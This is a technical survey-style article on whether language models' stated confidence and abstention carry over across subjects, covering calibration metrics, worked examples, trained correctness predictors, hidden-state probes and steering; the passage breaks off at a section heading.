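# Transfer of stated confidence and abstention across knowledge domains in language models

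## Stated confidence, abstention and what can carry over to a new subject

Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that a language model writes with its answer, such as "90%" or "fairly certain". Most of the literature calls it verbalized confidence, and calls a phrase used instead of a number an epistemic marker. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". The two are related because a model should abstain when its confidence is low, but it can do either one well and the other badly.

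Grading stated confidence or abstention requires questions with known answers, so researchers use subjects such as trivia, school science and arithmetic. People then use the same models for tax law or drug interactions, where neither behavior has been graded. A good trivia score is useful there only if the behavior carries over from questions like those tested (in-domain) to questions that differ in subject, format or difficulty (out-of-domain). It can carry over in part, as when a model still gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones but states far too much confidence in all of them. Whether that is good enough depends on how people use the confidence numbers.

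### Where the number comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) divides methods of obtaining a model's confidence into three families: token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and verbalized confidence.

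The obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to average, in some way, the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answer. But *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that these probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. If a claim has many paraphrases, each one can get a low probability even when the claim itself is very likely to be true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using lettered options, so that probability was no longer split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In that format, the probabilities from the paper's largest models matched the frequency of right answers well.

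Agreement among samples can be measured without access to the model's internals, by asking the same question several times with some randomness and counting how often the same answer comes back. But a model can also repeat the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong answer. These numbers are very small, but they are enough to show that the failure exists.

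A stated confidence is simply more text. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), an early comparison of ways to elicit it, describes the model as expressing its confidence "in token space", as a number or a phrase. *ConfTuner* (2025) writes the step out. After the prefix "Confidence: " the model has a score fᵢ for each of the tokens 0 to 100, and among those tokens the probability of writing the number i is

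qᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The confidence a model states is different from the probability of the token it uses to state it. A model may write "80" because "80" was the likeliest token at that point, with a probability of 0.35. Ordinary text generation doesn't ensure that answers marked 80 are right 80% of the time.

Studies differ on what the stated number reflects. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports results suggesting that stated confidence imitates how people express confidence in the training text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found internal activity in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, that looks more like an evaluation of the answer. It occurs at the line break right after the answer, before the model has processed the request for a confidence. When they copied the activity at that position from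 a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The activity there also predicted variation in the stated number that token probabilities could not explain. When they scrambled the answer and then restored only this position, only part of the original confidence came back, so other pathways probably contribute.

If models copy expressions of confidence from human writing, their stated confidence should depend on how people write about each subject, whereas a check of the answer against the question might work on chemistry much as it does on history. That is a guess based on mechanism, and a model with a real internal signal can still state an inaccurate confidence level. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave models ready-made answers to rate, and the stated confidence barely separated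 correct answers from plausible wrong ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same questions.

### The measures

Take N graded answers. Write p for the confidence stated with an answer and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p,

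P(y = 1 | p) = p

so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Nobody can check this at each exact value with a finite number of answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore groups answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, accₖ is the share of them that are right, and confₖ is their average stated confidence. A score of zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, as Geng, Cai and colleagues note in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023). A worse problem for comparisons across subjects is that errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose answers given with a confidence of 0.6 are right 30% of the time in one subject and 90% in another. If the bin contains equal numbers from each subject, 60% of its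 answers are right and the ECE is 0.

The Brier score does without bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) builds a training reward on it for that reason. Even a perfectly calibrated model scores above 0 unless it is certain every time, because an answer given at 0.6 confidence adds to the score whether it is right or wrong.

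Discrimination is a separate matter. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask which got the higher confidence. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is

AUROC = P(p of the right answer > p of the wrong one) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The half-credit for ties matters because stated confidences can bunch on very few values. In one test in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point scale. The paper also gives an extreme case of discrimination without calibration, in which a model states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but it is massively overconfident. Conversely, a model that states 75% confidence in every answer, in a subject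 where it gets 75% right, has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, and its user learns nothing about which answers to check.

For abstention, choose an answering threshold t and withhold every answer with a confidence below it. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(t) = (answers with p ≥ t) / N

risk(t) = (wrong answers with p ≥ t) / (answers with p ≥ t)

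*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) uses the same ratio for classifiers in general, under the name selective risk. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, so a fair comparison of two systems uses their risk at the same coverage.

Each of these numbers also depends on how researchers obtained the confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, summarize earlier studies as consistently finding that token probabilities discriminate better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets. They kept every answer and every stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The token score had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757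 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is better than the first result and worse than the second. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. Comparing a trivia result from one paper with a medical result from another therefore partly means comparing prompts.

### One model, two subjects

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects. In both, it states a confidence of 0.9 on 50 answers and 0.6 on the other 50. In subject A, 45 of the 0.9 answers and 30 of the 0.6 answers are correct. In subject B, 30 of the 0.9 answers and 15 of the 0.6 answers are correct.

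| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 45% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.315 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| Risk at threshold 0.75 | 10% | 40% |

The AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one, counting ties as half. Subject A has 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs. In 900 of these, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and in 825 the two tie, so the AUROC is (900 + 412.5) / 1,875 = 0.70. Subject B has 2,475 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,050 of them and the two tie in 1,125, so its AUROC is 0.65.

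The ranking of right above wrong answers has mostly carried over. In both subjects, an answer given at 0.9 confidence is much more likely to be right than one given at 0.6. The confidence levels themselves have not carried over, because each is 0.3 too high in B. The loss would therefore look modest in a report that gave only AUROC and severe in one that gave only ECE. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It rises by 0.15, of which 0.09 comes from miscalibration and the rest from its being harder to predict whether B's answers are right.

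The level of stated confidence is easier to repair than its ranking of answers. Subtracting 0.3 from every stated confidence on subject B returns the ECE to 0 and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Such relabeling cannot restore a lost ranking, because it moves all answers with the same stated confidence together. Finding the 0.3 requires graded answers from subject B, which are usually unavailable for a new subject.

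Even the small fall in AUROC may not mean that the model has become worse at judging its own answers. Servajean and Servajean point out that AUROC depends on how well the model does the task, because that limits how much information its confidence could draw on. AUROC may therefore fall just because a subject is harder. They instead use a ratio from psychology, meta-d′ divided by d′. Here d′ measures how well the model separates the two options in the task, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence uses all the available information. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on three tasks, by amounts that varied with the model and the task. The method needs two-choice questions, which rules out a lot of ordinary use, and recent work has questioned whether the ratio is as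 independent of task performance as its users once thought.

When questions from both subjects arrive in one stream, the error in level becomes an error in ranking. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) makes this point about miscalibration that affects only some inputs. If the 200 answers above are pooled, a 0.9 from B ranks level with a 0.9 from A and above a 0.6 from A, even though it is right 60% of the time, the same as the 0.6 from A. The pooled AUROC is 0.66, but it would be 0.73 if the confidences were first corrected for each subject.

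### When an answer is worth giving

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Score +1 for a right answer, −c for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the true probability that the answer is right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That beats 0 when p(1 + c) > c, or

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (c = 1), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 when c = 3 and to 0.9 when c = 9.

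*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule in reverse, deriving the penalty from the threshold. It proposes that test instructions state a threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty (c = 0), so the threshold is 0 and even a wild guess never lowers the score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper surveys give no credit for "I don't know".

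With c = 3, the system answers when its stated confidence is 0.9 and abstains when it is 0.6. On subject A, this rule earns 45 − 3 × 5 = +30 points. On subject B, it earns 30 − 3 × 20 = −30, whereas abstaining on every question would have earned 0. The rule loses points on B because its derivation assumed that the stated probabilities were accurate, and on B they are not.

The surviving ranking is still useful at other values of c. With c = 1, the rule answers everything on B and scores 45 − 55 = −10. Moving the cutoff on the stated number from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 raises the score to 30 − 20 = +10. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved the general result in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. For a given classifier, the best rule for withholding answers needs only a score that correctly ranks inputs by risk, a suitable cutoff on that score, and a random choice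 for inputs exactly at the cutoff.

That might suggest that the threshold is just the level problem again. It isn't, because people often choose a threshold to hit a target risk, and then it depends on the mix of questions. Take a subject C with 50 answers at 0.8, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 30 are right. Calibration is perfect. A user who settled on 0.75 because it kept risk at 10% on subject A will get 20% here. (Under the c = 3 scoring the cutoff is still the correct one and earns +10. What fails to carry over is the promise about risk.)

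In selective answering, someone outside the model applies the confidence threshold, but a model that abstains by itself has to apply one implicitly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, estimated this threshold for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions with four answer options, calibrated its token probabilities on a separate set, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and its likelihood of abstaining changed gradually on either side of that point. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they had accounted for token probabilities, although token probabilities were better at predicting which answers were right. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same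 extra option, abstained only 4% of the time.

Researchers added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to Gemma 3 27B's internal activity, which moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. They estimated that about two thirds of that effect came from changes in confidence and about a quarter from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. A training method could alter either one, so a higher abstention rate doesn't by itself show which one changed.

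Decisions made at a fixed threshold also vary somewhat when the subject stays the same. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8 changed. Any loss on a new subject should be compared with this variation.

### What people mean by a new domain

Kamath and colleagues count each question-answering dataset as a domain. This convention is workable and common, but moving to another dataset can change at least four things at once.

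One thing that can change is the subject, for example from chemistry to history, but it rarely changes alone. MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 categories, comes close to changing only the subject because all its questions are multiple choice, though some categories are much harder than others.

A change in difficulty is the easiest change to mistake for a change of subject. Lin and colleagues separate the two in their arithmetic tests, where GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the addition and subtraction tasks used for training and 65% on a test set whose questions allow several correct answers. A model that kept the same average confidence would look badly underconfident on the test set, even if it perfectly ranked its answers by how likely they were to be correct. In the two-subject example, accuracy instead falls from 75% to 45%, and the table does not show whether B is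 unfamiliar or merely hard.

Answer format affects accuracy and calibration even when the subject stays the same. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the lettered options with "none of the above", both got significantly worse. Format also affects whether a low confidence is reasonable. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 5% confidence in the chosen answer makes little sense, but it may be about right for an open question about an obscure date.

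Kamath and colleagues distinguish questions that no system or person could answer from the given passage from questions that a particular model would get wrong. Abstaining is correct in both cases, but recognizing that a passage lacks a fact is a different skill from recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge, and practice at one may not help with the other. Experiments can also mix these two reasons for abstaining. The prompt that let GPT-4o abstain warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the choices, though all of them did. Some of its abstentions may have been due more to the warning than to low confidence.

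Many transfer experiments change several of these together. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they know the answer, called P(IK). Testing how this prediction transferred from trivia to arithmetic and Python code changed subject, format and difficulty at once. If a prediction does poorly in such a test, we can't tell from the result which of these changes was responsible.

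## Trained predictors of what a model knows, tested on new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tried two ways to estimate the probability that a model is right without asking it to write a number. For P(True), the model samples an answer, then receives a prompt with the question, that answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it assigns to "(A)". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is estimated before the model generates an answer.

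P(True) requires no training, but its calibration depended on having examples from the dataset being tested. With a fixed prompt of six worked examples, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters (52B), separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well but was badly calibrated. Almost all its arithmetic answers got a P(True) above 0.5. With 20 examples from the same dataset as the test question, calibration became reasonable, while AUROC improved less.

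For P(IK), the researchers added a value head to the model, a small extra output separate from those that predict the next token. It gives one number at the last token of the question. To make training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best prediction for it was two thirds. They then fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. They had also tried training the model to write P(IK) as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains on new tasks, so they kept the head. Because P(IK) comes from the head and doesn't appear in the model's answer, it is not a stated confidence.

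### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

One version of the predictor was trained only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Another was trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python function writing and LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table compares the two versions for the 52B model. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

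| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

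Arithmetic shows most clearly that a predictor's ranking can transfer to a new task even when the level of its probabilities does not. The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic questions better than it ranked trivia questions (0.928 against 0.864), yet its Brier score was worse on arithmetic (0.194 against 0.151). Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25, which is surprisingly close to 0.194 given how well the predictor ranked the questions. Training on arithmetic could improve the ranking only a little, but it cut the Brier score to 0.042.

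On LAMBADA neither part carried over. The trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to nearly every passage, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than a constant 0.5 would get. Most of the predictor's errors on new tasks were underconfident. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence if people use the score to decide what to check, but a system that withheld answers scored below 0.5 would have withheld many correct ones.

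GSM8K is the only out-of-domain test for the broadly trained version, since its training included the other four tasks. AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so variety in training does seem to help on a task outside it. But the direction of the error changed. The trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, and the broadly trained one was overconfident. Someone who had learned to adjust the first predictor's numbers upward would have made the second one's worse. (The Brier scores for GSM8K flatter both versions. The model failed most of these problems, and a low P(IK) on a failed problem costs almost nothing.)

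The predictor also responded to text it had not seen in training. P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. On GSM8K, longer hints raised P(IK) more. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than good hints did, and hints written for a different problem lowered it. These results rule out the possibility that the predictor relied only on how often the model fails on rodeo questions, but they don't show that 78% is the right probability for this one.

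*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports experiments that degraded models' knowledge in several ways and compared their confidence with their accuracy. Models were much more overconfident when relying on partial or out-of-date memory than when they had no relevant knowledge or answered from supplied evidence, even where accuracy was similar. A model's confidence may therefore be less reliable on a subject it has partial knowledge of than on one it has no knowledge of.

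### Learning from about a thousand graded answers

Kadavath and colleagues used Anthropic's own models. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) studied the question with the open models LLaMA-2 and Mistral, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their predictors received the proposed answer as well as the question, so they resemble P(True) but are trained.

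The predictors differed in how much their training altered the model. One was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden state (a long list of numbers describing the internal activity at some layer) as input and leaves the model unchanged. Another, LoRA + Prompt, asked the model in words whether the answer was correct and trained a small set of weights, added throughout the model, to make that reply accurate. Training used about 20,000 graded answers from a mix of benchmarks, although about 1,000 worked nearly as well.

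The results on new tasks favor fine-tuning the model over training a probe on it. LoRA + Prompt performed about as well on social-science questions as on other subjects, although its training data contained almost no social science. When trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended versions, it beat a probe trained on open-ended questions, while a probe trained on multiple-choice questions generalized poorly to the open-ended versions. LoRA + Prompt also gave lower probabilities to unanswerable questions than untrained methods did. However, good calibration depended on a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original's. Average ECE was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it. AUROC hardly changed (70.2% without, 71.6% with), so the level of confidence was again more fragile than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

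### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Some arithmetic tests run from "What is 4 plus 9?" to 622 × 363 − 596. A predictor can rank these questions by difficulty just by learning that long numbers are hard, and it could learn that from any model's mistakes. Trivia raises the same worry, because obscure questions often look obscure. A predictor that relies on such signs may not transfer, because they differ between subjects, whereas a model that could check its own memory might do so even on a subject it had never been trained to judge.

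Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's P(IK), its predicted probability that it knows the answer, reflects its own knowledge. They used two 12B models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and trained each to predict its own P(IK) on TriviaQA. They then compared the models on test questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. In both cases, the model that answered correctly had the higher average, but only by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

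They also trained each model to predict the other's results. For B's results, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For A's results, both starting models gave 0.863. Both experiments used only trivia, so they can't show whether the small advantage of starting from the same model carries over to other subjects.

Later work mostly found even less self-knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's correctness better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did. They also replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the questions could help. The resulting predictor still matched a probe, though it was clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) repeated the cross-prediction test at a larger scale, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict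 their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting its own.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that those tests may hide some self-knowledge. It studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose results (right or wrong) matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Anything in one model's hidden states that predicts its own success therefore also predicts the others' success. On full test sets, a probe on a model's own states mostly predicted that model's success no better than a probe on another model's states. On only the questions where the two models' results differed, the probe on the model's own states did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

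That 5% probably overstates the value of the target model's own signal. On these questions, the other model succeeds exactly when the target fails, so any signal of the other model's success that helped the outside probe on ordinary questions now misleads it. The gap reflects both this harm to the outside probe and the benefit of the target's own signal. The gap is still evidence that hidden states hold information specific to the model, at least when the task is to recall a fact.

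Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, controlled difficulty by giving image-and-text models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches has higher contrast, and varying how strongly the picture favored one answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the contrast task, the strength of the evidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the gap between the model's scores for the two answers with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. The score gap still predicted correctness among pictures with equally strong evidence. A model's confidence can therefore reflect more than the difficulty the experimenters set, though some pictures may be harder for any model than others of the same nominal strength. Judging contrast is also very different from answering questions in a field such as tax law, so the result may not carry over.

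Surface cues can be cruder than difficulty, such as the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that the length of a programming prompt was enough to predict above chance whether the model's code would pass its tests, so the study removed the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state before training a probe. Without such a correction, a probe can do well on one dataset by measuring length, and there is no reason to expect length to predict correctness on another dataset.

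### Moving a probe to another dataset

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest modern counterpart to the P(IK) experiment. They recorded the hidden states of six open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the end of each question, before any answer. For each model, they averaged the states separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a question's score is how far its state lies along that direction. Unlike P(IK) training, this method doesn't change the model.

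The table shows the range of AUROC over the six models. The text-based predictor was also trained on TriviaQA, but it used a numerical summary of the question's text and had no access to the model.

| Test questions | Probe from TriviaQA | Text-based predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
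| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text-based predictor beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models but lost most or all of that advantage on other tasks. It presumably learned which trivia topics are hard, which doesn't help with arithmetic. The probe kept most of its ranking ability on facts and simple sums, which is good evidence that the hidden state holds information that transfers better than topic does. Stated confidence was usually worse than the probe, but Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.913 on simple arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

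On GSM8K the probe performed close to chance, and more trivia examples didn't help. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on other GSM8K questions, so the model did have a usable signal of whether it would solve a word problem, but in a different direction. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were also mostly perpendicular to one another, except for those from cities and people. Trivia may have produced the direction that transferred best because its questions are so varied that no single cue works for all of them.

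The models answered only 10.7% to 44.3% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the one model trained for reasoning received no special prompt. Current models work through such problems at length and might give a different result.

Within mathematics, transfer looks much better. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to withhold answers on GSM8K and tested it without retraining on the competition problems in OlympiadBench, then did the reverse. The probe beat every untransferred baseline in both directions, and from GSM8K to OlympiadBench it nearly matched a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. OlympiadBench is much harder than GSM8K, but it involves the same kind of work. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where probes transferred well between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed between tasks that require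 different skills.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two, measuring how far their accuracy exceeded a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome. Llama's probes beat the baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 on the others, keeping 81% of their margin. The equivalent figures were −14% for Qwen, whose margin was small to begin with, and −54% for Gemma, meaning that the transferred probes did worse on average than the baseline. Gemma's probes had beaten Qwen's on their own datasets, so performance there didn't predict how well probes would transfer.

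A probe can score below the constant guess, giving a negative figure, and still rank right answers above wrong ones, because accuracy also depends on the cutoff. This can happen when the share of right answers in the target dataset is very different from that in the training dataset. Gemma's two worst results both came from moving probes to PopQA, and a misplaced cutoff could be part of the reason. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it would show whether the ranking was also poor.

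### What a transferred probe tracks

Even a probe that transfers may track the model's judgement of its own answer rather than the answer's correctness, because the two usually agree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them by looking for answers on which the model's judgement was wrong.

For each question, Lu sampled eight answers from the model, picked one right and one wrong, and separately asked the model whether each was correct. The useful cases are right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. For example, the model answered 197 for 14 × 14 and then assigned a probability of 0.86 to "Yes, that is correct". A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe for the model's opinion should score them lower.

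In four open models of up to 14 billion parameters, Lu trained probes on mathematics and tested them on questions about film casts, then did the reverse. An ordinary probe, trained only on whether answers were right, followed the model's opinion in all eight comparisons. Lu also estimated separate directions for opinion and correctness. In every comparison, the opinion direction transferred above chance while the correctness direction scored below chance, meaning it tended to rate wrong answers higher on these cases. The opinion direction also transferred to MMLU and to a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

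This test is deliberately hard. The model's judgment is confidently wrong on every case, so any signal that normally contributes to good judgment will look bad. Lu's sample also can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. On an ordinary mix of questions, a measure of the model's opinion that transfers across tasks could still have a respectable AUROC. But it would add nothing on wrong answers that the model would endorse if asked, which is where the model is most misleading.

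This also complicates a finding by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Questions the model answered with "I don't know" score lower on their correctness direction than even the questions it got wrong. They take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. That is a good description, but the direction is useful for catching errors only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate.

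### Internal accuracy and stated confidence

If hidden states can rank answers better than stated confidence does, some of the information in them doesn't reach the text. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked at where it might get lost. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and separated two tasks that people usually combine. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. In another, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to try.

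A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state under the solving prompt predicted how often the model would succeed over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated under a different prompt. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer (cosine similarity below 0.04), so moving the hidden state along one would barely change the reading on the other.

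Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the perpendicular directions for stated confidence and accuracy were no better aligned than those for unrelated quantities might be. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, in case single directions missed some overlap. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, against 79 for random sets. Stated confidence and accuracy may still be correlated across questions, because readings along two perpendicular directions can rise and fall together if the hidden states vary that way.

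Miao and Ungar also subtracted the model's average state under low confidence from its average state under high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The two differences were somewhat aligned when the model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of up to +0.26. More worryingly, they were opposed when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, with a cosine reaching −0.63 at another layer. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets mistaken for confidence. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to solve the problem seems to have been enough to cause the effect.

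They then changed the stated confidence directly by steering, or adding a direction to the hidden state while the model writes. They derived the direction from MATH, a set of competition problems, and applied it to three other datasets. On MMLU, changing the steering from strongly negative to strongly positive raised average stated confidence from 3.6% to 76.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.1% to 86.4% for Mistral-7B, but only from 58.3% to 68.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Results on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA were similar. Directions from the base models also worked on their versions trained to follow instructions, so that training had not removed whatever the steering acts on.

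Calibration needs a target for the model's stated confidence as well as a portable way to change it. Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of success on each question, then chose the steering strength that should make the model state that estimate. ECE fell from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral, from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. They report these gains only on MATH, and the method needs graded questions to fit the accuracy probe and correct its level. Steering could also make a model state the probe's estimate on history or medicine questions, but that estimate might be wrong if the probe had learned from mathematics.

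## How stated confidence varies by subject in models not trained for calibration

To find out how confident a model is, most people just ask it for a number. They use the model as its developer released it, with no probe, steering or extra training. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this with the models of the time in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* and found that most of the numbers fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5.

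A model that never goes below 80% can't be calibrated on a subject where it is right less than 80% of the time. ECE ignores the direction of the gap in each bin, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another, and the total is never smaller than the overall gap:

ECE ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|

If every stated confidence is at least 0.8 and accuracy is 0.3, the ECE is at least 0.5, whatever the questions are about. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work through the simplest case, a model that states the same confidence q for every answer. If its accuracy is a, then

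ECE = |a − q|

Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose the model's stated confidence q is 0.9 on every question. On a subject where it is right 90% of the time, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09. At 45% accuracy both scores are 0.45, and at 10% accuracy its ECE is 0.80 and its Brier score is 0.73. Its calibration gets worse only because its accuracy falls, so a bad score on a new subject may mean only that the subject is hard. We also need to know how far models lower their confidence as questions get harder, and whether the amount depends on the subject.

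### Overconfidence on hard tests, underconfidence on easy ones

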